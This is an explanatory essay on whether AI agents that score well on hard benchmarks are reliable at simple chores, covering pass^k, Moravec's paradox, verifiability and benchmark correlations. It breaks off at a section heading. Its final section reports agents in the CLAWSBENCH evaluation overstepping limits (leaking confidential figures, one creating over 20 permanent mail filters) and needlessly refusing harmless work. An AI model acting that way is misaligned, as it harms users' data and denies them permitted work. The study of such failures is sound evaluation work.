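# Whether AI agents that excel at hard tasks are reliable at simple ones

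## What the question asks and how reliability is measured

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model scores 53.6% on a test of everyday visual judgement, such as whether a car would fit between two others, while people score 93.1%.

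Both kinds of result matter to anyone who hands work to such a model. AI assistants now arrange appointments, check bills and plan trips for the general public. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of such chores, cites Meta's October 2026 report that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its assistant, Muse, within six weeks of launch. Companies advertise new models with their scores on difficult tests, and buyers would like to tell from those scores how often a model will get ordinary work wrong. Whether they can depends on what "simple", "predict" and "reliable" mean, and on how failures are counted.

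### Agents, benchmarks and simple tasks

An agent is an AI model that uses tools over several steps to finish a task. It opens files, searches the web, fills in forms or sends messages, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. The visual test above measures an ability that agents need, but it does not test models working as agents, because each model only answers one question about one photograph. When Guo and colleagues gave models tools for manipulating the images, the gap between models and people narrowed but did not close.

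A success rate describes a model together with its harness, the software that controls the model's tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. Changing the harness can change the result considerably. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, passed 64.7% of attempts at the ShellBench tasks in one harness and 53.2% in another. The gap is larger between the published scores of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. OpenAI reports 99.9%, while ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports 62.7% with its standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

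A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or agents. The usual result is a success rate, or accuracy, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this figure can be too high, because developers can optimise a model for any task precise enough to grade automatically and because test questions leak into training data. They argue that it can also be too low, because an agent that could do the job gets stuck on a CAPTCHA or reaches a website's request limit.

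A hard task is one that few people can do without long training, such as proving a new theorem. A simple task is one that an ordinary adult, given the same information, completes nearly every time, such as copying a meeting date from an email into a calendar. Both definitions are based on human difficulty, because if "simple" meant "easy for the model", models would be reliable at simple tasks by definition. People also judge by human difficulty when they delegate. An office manager who has seen a new colleague prepare the annual accounts does not test whether that colleague can copy a date, and will be inclined to trust software in the same way.

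Human difficulty needs to be measured, since a task can look simple and still be hard for people. Guo and colleagues excluded every question that required symbolic calculation, academic knowledge or professional training. Each remaining question had to pass three independent reviews, and 522 of 3,466 drafts survived. Twenty people then answered the questions under the same conditions as the models. They failed on nearly 7%, so a model's failure rate should be compared with that figure rather than with zero. Koc and colleagues built ShellBench's 100 tasks from clusters of more than ten million real user requests. This shows that the tasks are common, but not that an adult looking through a folder of 188 files (the median for these tasks) would get them right nearly every time.

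Some simple tasks are also feedback-dependent, meaning that finishing them requires acting or looking, observing the result and adjusting the next step. Booking a restaurant table online is an example, because the free slots appear only after the user picks a date, and the chosen slot may be gone by the time the form goes through. Tracing one cable through a tangle is another, because the viewer has to go back to the last crossing whenever their eye slips onto the wrong cable. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) consists of visual tasks that require this kind of repeated looking. Three people averaged 96.1% on them, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Mathematics exam problems usually don't depend on feedback, since everything the solver needs is on the page from the start.

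### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that scores on hard benchmarks predict failures on simple tasks can be about differences between models, differences between tasks for a single model, or changes over time. Evidence for one version of the claim can be poor evidence for the others.

Across models, the claim is that those with higher scores on hard tasks fail less often at simple ones. Researchers test this by correlating the two sets of results across many models. If the claim is true, the rankings should be similar, as they are for the four models that took both ShellBench and the visual test. These models finished in the same order on each: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and, far behind, GPT-6 Luna. However, four models are too few to prove much, the middle two are within the margin of error on the visual questions, and neither test is hard in the sense above.

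Within one model, the claim is that success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones. That inference is unsafe for models, though it is usually safe for people, because people learn difficult material on top of easy material; a student who can integrate can add. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on research mathematics but fails almost half of a set of questions that most adults get right. This unevenness is commonly called jaggedness. The same model also has the best visual score of all 25 that Guo and colleagues tested, so the ranking claim can hold while the inference from hard tasks to easy ones fails.

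The question over time is whether simple failures disappear as scores rise from one release to the next. OpenAI's Sol models show that improvement can be irregular. On the visual questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6%. An observer would have called the problem stubborn after seeing only the first two scores, but might have expected it to be gone within a few releases after seeing only the last two.

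### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

Suppose that the ranking claim holds as strictly as it possibly could. Five imaginary models take a hard benchmark and afterwards do a large number of simple jobs, with these results:

| Benchmark score | Simple jobs failed | Failures in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 120 |
| 60 | 10% | 100 |
| 70 | 8% | 80 |
| 80 | 6% | 60 |
| 90 | 4% | 40 |

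Each additional ten points on the benchmark lowers the failure rate by two percentage points. The correlation between score and failure is exactly −1, so a buyer can pick the best of the five models by benchmark score alone. That model still fails on 40 of every 1,000 jobs. A firm that gives it 1,000 invoices a day ends each day with 40 wrong ones and doesn't know which they are. The failure rate here, in percent, is 22 minus one fifth of the score, so if the line continued, even a model with a perfect 100 would fail on 2% of the jobs, or 20 in 1,000.

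The correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, regardless of how high that line is. If every failure rate in the table were 30 percentage points higher, so that the five models failed 42, 40, 38, 36 and 34% of the time, the correlation would still be −1. A correlation alone therefore can't show whether any of the models is fit for use. Judging that requires the failure rate on jobs like those the agent will do, and some idea of how much harm a failure does. Forty payments to the wrong account in 1,000 are much more serious than forty clumsy subject lines in 1,000 emails, so the acceptable failure rate has to be set as part of the decision to deploy.

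### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Agents with the same average failure rate can behave very differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, not how often it succeeds on average. The paper uses twelve metrics to measure reliability and the harm that failures cause. The most basic thing they cover is what happens when an agent attempts the same task again.

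Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k of them succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

and in both cases one takes the average over all tasks in the benchmark. For a single attempt the two are equal, and both are then simply the success rate. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level and pass^k can only fall or stay level.

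The two measures come from different kinds of work. Pass@k is older and comes from tests of code generation, according to *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks. A programmer who has automatic tests can let a model write ten versions of a piece of code and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer, and the tenth customer with a given problem expects the same treatment as the first.

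Mathematics is close to a pure case of the older measure. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checking programs accepted it, and the community certified it as correct a day after its release. Any failed attempts before it don't detract from the result, but for the same reason the result is a poor guide to ordinary attempts. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about best-case demonstrations in general, noting that a single success can establish that something is feasible but is little guide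 to what to expect on a typical try.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. *τ-bench* instead estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs, that share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 3, four of the ten possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

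### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other ten. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| | Single attempt | All of five succeed (pass^5) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
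| Agent B | 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Agent A gets the same result every time it repeats a task. Agent B has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of succeeding at a given task five times in a row, and a one in 100,000 chance of failing it five times in a row. The two agents would look equal on an ordinary leaderboard, which runs each task once. A second run of the benchmark is enough to tell them apart, because agent A fails the same ten tasks again, while agent B's two sets of failures have one task in common on average.

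Agent A is easier to deploy. A firm can try each kind of job several times before launch, find the ten that go wrong, give those to people and leave the other ninety to the agent. The firm can't divide the work this way with agent B. Any of its outputs may be wrong, so someone has to check them all, which may take as long as doing the work. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that gets 90% of tasks right but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, yet be unacceptable where its output takes effect at once.

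The preference for agent A assumes that the firm can recognise the ten bad tasks in new wording. If those tasks have nothing visible in common, one request in ten will fail without warning and most of agent A's advantage is gone. The preference also assumes that checking results takes a lot of work. If there is an easy, trustworthy check and a failed attempt does no damage, agent B is better, because the firm can rerun it until the check passes and complete almost every job, while agent A will keep failing at the same ten tasks. This is true of code with a good set of automatic tests, but not of refunds, because paying the wrong customer does damage on the first attempt.

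Real agents fall somewhere between the two types, which is why *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the tasks an agent solves on every run from those it solves only on some. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. In sets of three attempts at the same task, it succeeded at least once in 75.1% of sets and all three times in 48.8%. With the same average, a type A agent would score 62.5% on all three measures, while a type B agent would succeed at least once in 94.7% of sets and all three times in 24.4%. By this rough comparison, Astra is somewhat nearer to type A. It failed all three attempts in about a quarter of the sets. In another 26.3%, its outcome changed between attempts, so a single trial before launch would have been a poor predictor of later results.

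An agent's place on this scale can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* divides its tasks into groups, including one labelled "go" and one labelled "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, as agent A's did. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on those tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern.

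## Moravec's paradox as a forecast about AI agents

If an agent's failures depend on the kind of task, a buyer needs to predict which kinds will go wrong. The best-known candidate for making that prediction is Moravec's paradox, which in its popular form holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. The idea goes back to the 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible.

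### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the pattern by natural selection. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, so large parts of the human brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it, and people do it slowly and with effort. They take the effort as a sign that reasoning is inherently difficult and overlook the far greater computation needed to catch a ball.

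Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the work of the human retina and ten trillion for the whole brain. By this estimate, average computers of the day were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. Moravec recalled that when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

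Because computers were getting faster, the argument also implied a timetable. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as rising water. The water had covered arithmetic and was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, and Moravec expected the water to cover them within another half century. On this account, machines will eventually stop failing at simple tasks, but later than they stop failing at mathematics.

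### From robots to software agents

An agent that books restaurant tables has no legs to control, so the paradox applies to it only with some extra steps:

1. Skills that evolution has refined for a long time take more computation to reproduce than recent ones.
2. People use the old skills without effort and therefore underrate them.
3. The old skills go beyond movement. In 1991 Moravec also counted common sense and intuitive visual problem solving among the things computers did badly, and gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.
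4. Office chores draw on these skills. An agent has to find the right button on a cluttered screen, or realise that "the usual place" means last month's restaurant.
5. Agents should therefore keep failing at chores long after they can prove theorems.

The fourth step is the weakest. Web forms and calendar apps are newer than algebra, and copying a date from one to the other is the kind of symbol handling that computers have always been good at. Moravec's own argument predicts that agents will struggle with the parts of a chore that involve vision or understanding people, but not with the clerical parts, while the popular version predicts that they will struggle with all of it. GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% on everyday visual questions is consistent with both versions, but an agent that read a cluttered screen correctly and then typed the wrong date would fit only the popular one.

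### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued against the paradox in January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. His main objection is that nobody has ever tested it. A test would sample from all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Researchers who say the paradox holds up are thinking only of tasks that interest their field, which are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. Playing soccer interests them because people can do it and machines can't yet, and searching the web does because machines do it well and the result is useful. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

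Invented counts show how much this matters. Suppose there are 400 tasks, spread evenly:

| All tasks | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 100 |

Half of the tasks in each row are hard for AI, so knowing how hard a task is for people is no help in guessing how hard it is for AI. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)), which here is zero. Now suppose that researchers remember every task in the two interesting cells but only one in ten of the others:

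| Remembered tasks | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 10 |

The correlation is now −0.82. If they forgot all the dull tasks, it would be −1. The same forgetting can reverse a real positive relationship. With 150 tasks in each dull cell and 50 in each interesting one, the true correlation is +0.5, but if they forget nine in ten of the dull tasks, the correlation among the tasks they remember is −0.54.

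An earlier post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes much the same argument and concludes that the two kinds of difficulty have little or no correlation. That conclusion is too strong. Selection explains why people would believe in a negative correlation even if there were none, but it leaves the true correlation unknown. A firm that wants chores done only needs to know how often AI finds easy tasks hard, which is the top row of the table. Selection distorts that figure just as much, raising it from 50% in the full table to 91% in the remembered one. Collections of embarrassing AI failures are distorted in the same way, while tasks drawn from real user requests, as in ShellBench, come closer to a fair sample.

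Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary argument. Reasoning, even if recent, builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps a machine cannot acquire it separately. Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. These programs succeeded only in closed domains, where a complete set of rules covers everything that can happen. They quickly went wrong in open domains because real problems require common sense. If common sense is hard for AI, as believers in the paradox say, then reasoning about the real world can't be easy for it.

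People cited computer vision, the other historical example, as proof of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas were older than *Mind Children*, but the improvement also required the use of graphics processors. Narayanan concludes that calling a skill "hard" doesn't help predict a breakthrough, and that counting on robots to stay clumsy is false comfort. This is a stronger objection to the slogan than to Moravec, who blamed the poor state of machine vision largely on a shortage of computing power and expected faster hardware to help.

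### Narayanan's claims and the mathematics of 2026

The essay goes beyond the paradox and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. That claim is no longer tenable for mathematics, because ten months after the essay, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

The essay also makes the narrower claim that AI cannot yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research. The proof doesn't settle this, because software can check a proof but not a legal strategy. However, research mathematics is nothing like the extremely narrow domains to which Narayanan confined symbolic reasoning, so the distinction between open-ended and closed domains holds only if "closed" means that results can be checked, however large the problem. Narayanan comes close to this definition in suggesting that AI may be held back in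 law because nobody can give it immediate, accurate marks on millions of practice arguments. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, observes that AI doesn't seem close to transforming the work of lawyers, architects or salespeople the way it is transforming mathematics and programming. This is weak support for the essay's claim, since professions can be slow to adopt a tool that already works.

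Narayanan's remark about NP-complete problems is irrelevant here because any limit on solving them would apply to people as much as to machines. One such problem is deciding whether a set of parcels will fit into a given number of vans. No known method solves every case of these problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most experts suspect, without proof, that none exists.

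The proof also shows that tasks can move between cells, so fast progress on hard problems alone can make the paradox truer. In January the Riemann hypothesis was hard for both people and AI. One success doesn't make such problems easy for AI. But if half the tasks in the bottom-right cell of the first table moved to the bottom-left cell while the simple tasks stayed where they were, the bottom row would be 150 and 50, and the correlation would fall from zero to −0.26.

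### Practice with automatic checks

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers a rival to the evolutionary explanation. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, he argues that AI improves fastest at tasks it can practise. To practise a task, a model must be able to restart it, attempt it many times, and have a program score each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. Code meets these conditions because tests pass or fail, and mathematics because answers are right or wrong. Without automatic scoring, a model's progress depends on imitating examples or on skills carrying over from other tasks.

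Developers also choose what to train for. In an April 2026 post that Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy adds that programming is worth more to business customers, so developers assign the largest share of their teams to improving it. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives chess as an example, attributing the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data in the training material, though many people took it as a sign of general progress.

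This second factor makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute any success on a task without a check to skill that carried over, and any failure on a task with a check to neglect by the developer. Karpathy also concedes that almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. No general solution had arrived when The Decoder published *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, which mentions earlier rumours that OpenAI had a universal verifier and notes that nothing concrete had come of them.

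Even a good check may reward the wrong behaviour if the training conditions differ from the real task. Lee compares this to robotics. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and it then walked in reality without changes, but the same approach works less well for many other tasks. An agent trained on imitation shopping sites could likewise fail on a real one.

### Jagged intelligence

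Karpathy calls the resulting mixture of strengths and gaps "jagged". Moravec pictured AI capability as level water rising over an uneven landscape of human ability, but jaggedness means that AI capability is uneven too.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how AI performance can be uneven even across similar tasks. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but an AI model can solve a problem and then fail a near copy of it. In one study she describes, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Several models did much worse, although the arithmetic was unchanged. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is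 now.

Mitchell traces jaggedness to how models learn. Language models start by predicting text, whereas people seek out information, act on the world and care about what happens. If Mitchell is right, adding automatic checks will make models reliable on one task at a time, but not on similar tasks. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for jaggedness itself, because uneven training would also make models fail at near copies of tasks they can do.

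### A narrower defence of the paradox

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI a year before Narayanan's essay, Ege Erdil (2024) defends a version of the paradox to which the selection critique barely applies. Erdil accepts that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI, and defends only the contrast between formal reasoning and perception or movement. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

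Erdil also revises the explanation. The human genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections, so evolution must have improved the brain's design and its ways of learning instead. These improvements would have been greatest for old skills in which getting better gave animals a large advantage. Nearly everyone now has these skills to about the same degree, and they look easy because people judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average. This implies that the wider the gap between average and best performers with equal training, the sooner AI should take over a task. The forecast doesn't depend on which tasks AI researchers find interesting.

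On that basis, Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. The forecast has held up well so far. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, found physical AI still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. Self-driving cars are an exception. Driving is all perception and movement, yet according to Narayanan the cars are already much safer than human drivers. But Karpathy's theory fits the same successes, because mathematics and code are also the easiest work to check. Erdil's measure is also a poor guide to clerical chores such as copying a date, at which people hardly differ because the task is trivial, not because evolution perfected the skill.

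### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Suppose an agent has to go through a week's messages and pick out those that need an answer before Friday. Most adults can do this with their own mail, but no program can mark the result, because it depends on what the senders meant. Two other simple chores can be checked automatically, and the accounts disagree about them:

| Chore | Moravec's argument | Popular version | Verifiability |
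|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out urgent messages (no automatic check) | Hard, since it takes social understanding | Hard | Slow to improve unless skills carry over |
| Copy a date into a calendar (checkable) | Easy | Hard | Easy if developers train for it |
| Trace a cable in a computer-drawn tangle (checkable) | Hard | Hard | Quick to improve once developers train for it |

Narayanan's critique would lead a user to trust an agent less with the open-ended messages than with the calendar, though it makes no forecast based on how hard people find these tasks. Mitchell's account suggests that an agent might sort messages well one week and badly the next, for no reason its user can see.

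Moravec and Karpathy both predict trouble here, so the messages can't be used to decide between them. A better test would take a random sample of real chores, keep the simple ones, and sort them by whether they need perception or social understanding and whether a program can check them. Human judges would have to grade the ones a program can't check. Failures concentrated in perceptual chores, whether checkable or not, would favour Moravec, while failures concentrated in uncheckable chores, whether perceptual or clerical, would favour Karpathy.

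A training experiment would give even stronger evidence. A developer could build an automatic check for one perceptual chore, train a model on it, and then test the model on that chore, on close variants and in real use. Quick improvement on the trained chore would support Karpathy, failure on the variants would support Mitchell, and failure only in real use would support Lee. Outsiders can't learn this from published scores because they rarely know what a model was trained on. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's visual score was 15 points higher than its predecessor's, but the gain could have come from either more computing power or a new set of training images.

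## How far scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. This counts against the view that AI ability is jagged, which implies that a model's strength at one task is a poor guide to its strength at another. When Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.73. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This is the best evidence that skill carries over between tasks, and it gives buyers some reason to hope that a model with high scores on hard problems will also fail less at simple ones.

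### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a "general factor". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that the term refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities there are.

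To look for such a factor in AI, researchers make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The commonest method, principal component analysis, then works as follows:

1. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate.
2. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores, which yields one number per model. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always produce a bigger spread.
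3. Choose the weights that make these numbers vary as much as possible between models. The result is the first principal component.
4. Divide its variance by the total variance, which after rescaling equals the number of benchmarks.

If all the weights are positive, a better score on any benchmark raises a model's total, and researchers call the component general capability. Its share of the variance depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair among k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. With twelve benchmarks, that would be 8% if r were 0 and 81% if r were 0.79.

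Real scores come close to the second case. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a related method and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a share of only about half, using a table in which Epoch had to fill many gaps with estimates.

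Epoch AI also combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The scale measures difficulty for models rather than for people, so a benchmark of chores that any adult can do may rank high on it, and a high index doesn't guarantee that a model can do those chores.

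The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. Most of the ten benchmarks behind the 75% figure test graduate-level science, competition mathematics, coding or other difficult work. A factor drawn from them shows that models good at one kind of hard task tend to be good at others, but it doesn't show whether those models are reliable at simple tasks.

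### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Leaving a benchmark out and predicting it from the rest is a stricter test than describing a complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues did this in their 2024 work on observational scaling laws. They reduced the scores of existing models to a few principal components and used these to predict other results, including performance as agents, instead of training a series of models of increasing size. In the same year, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models, and their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters in a model. Both studies are dated, because the models are obsolete and developers of leading models mostly keep parameter counts secret.

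Zhu ran a newer version on scores from July 2026. For each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, including two customer service tests from the τ-bench family, Zhu predicted models' scores from their averages on the other eleven benchmarks. These averages accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and using three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81%. This rules out the extreme form of jaggedness in which different abilities are unrelated. It doesn't show how well exam results alone predict performance on work benchmarks, because the eleven predictors included the other three work benchmarks.

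Scores might also rise together because developers improve many separate abilities that customers want. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single ability governs performance on everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but chores that no developer has trained for would improve along with everything else in the deep world and lag behind in the contingent one.

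Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component, the largest pattern in the scores after general capability. It gives positive weights to simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding and FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it and GPT-5 lowest, which Epoch attributes to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The component was only borderline significant. If it is real, research mathematics and office work are among the pairs for which general capability is least informative, which matters to anyone who reads mathematics scores before buying an office assistant.

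### Models from different years

Pooling old and new models can produce a high correlation between two benchmarks even if their scores are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose four old models score 10 or 20 on each benchmark, in all four combinations, and four new models score 80 or 90 in the same way. The correlation is zero within each group but 0.98 across all eight models.

Epoch AI warns that its own figures have this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release timing and model scale alone accounted for 46% of the differences on the four work benchmarks. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from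 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no fall.

As Zhu stresses, the trend over time is partly real progress. A pooled correlation is therefore reasonable evidence that next year's models will do better on many benchmarks at once, but much weaker evidence about which of this month's models to buy.

### The best models compared

Restricting the comparison to the best models has the opposite effect. If they all have nearly the same score on one benchmark, that score can't explain much of how they differ on another. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at r across all models, and that a buyer looks only at models whose scores on the first are u times as spread out. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation among those models is

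ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.8 and a quarter of the original spread, it falls to 0.32.

Models with nearly equal scores on one software engineering benchmark can score very differently on another. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave these four and three other models 100 new tasks that practising engineers had written for codebases they knew well. The four scored between 32.5% and 67.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, third on DeepSWE, came sixth of seven. The tests differ in their harnesses and scoring rules, which may account for some of the change. Still, a buyer who relied on DeepSWE to choose among the four could have picked a model that scored less than half as high as the best of them on the new tasks.

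The smaller correlation is therefore the relevant one for someone choosing among the leading models, and correcting it upwards would be a mistake. The correction makes sense only for judging whether skill on one benchmark carries over to others among models in general.

ExpertCrowd-SWE also reports a correlation of 0.42 between the task-by-task scores of the two leading models, Opus 5.5 and Astra. This measures whether the two models do well on the same tasks, not whether models that do well on one benchmark do well on another. Their average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%, are within the margin of error of each other, but on 14 of the 100 tasks their scores were at least 40 points apart, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

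Random variation explains little of this disagreement, since each task score is an average of five runs. A rough correction based on the published spreads raises the correlation only to about 0.45. The choice of tasks probably matters more. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current models. Including easy tasks, on which both leaders would have succeeded, would have raised the correlation. A strong general factor is compatible with this disagreement because it is calculated from averages. It can show that two models are about equally good, but not which tasks either will fail.

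### Success and unsafe actions

A failed chore may leave the work undone, or it may do damage. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, measured both in imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Twenty tasks tested whether agents finished ordinary work. Another 24 tempted them into harmful actions, such as sending confidential figures to outsiders. These are the results for six models in the same harness, with full instructions:

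| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% |

The most successful model tied for the most harmful actions, but the correlation between the two columns is only −0.08. Without Flash-Lite, it is +0.88. A result that depends so heavily on one model can't show whether more capable agents are generally more dangerous, and Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the models on either measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang and Han, 2026) reports a similar problem with small samples. Two agent-safety benchmarks seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

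A low rate of harmful actions isn't always a sign of good judgement. Without the extra instructions, the six models completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. They took harmful actions in at most 4% of the safety tests, mainly because they got so little done. GPT-5.4's low rate of harmful actions was partly due to needless refusals, since it gave up on 39 attempts after reading a harmless warning about authentication. Opus 4.6 sometimes did too much. Asked to clean up a mailbox once, it created more than 20 permanent filters. A buyer who looked only at completion rates would not have seen either problem.

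### Noisy scores

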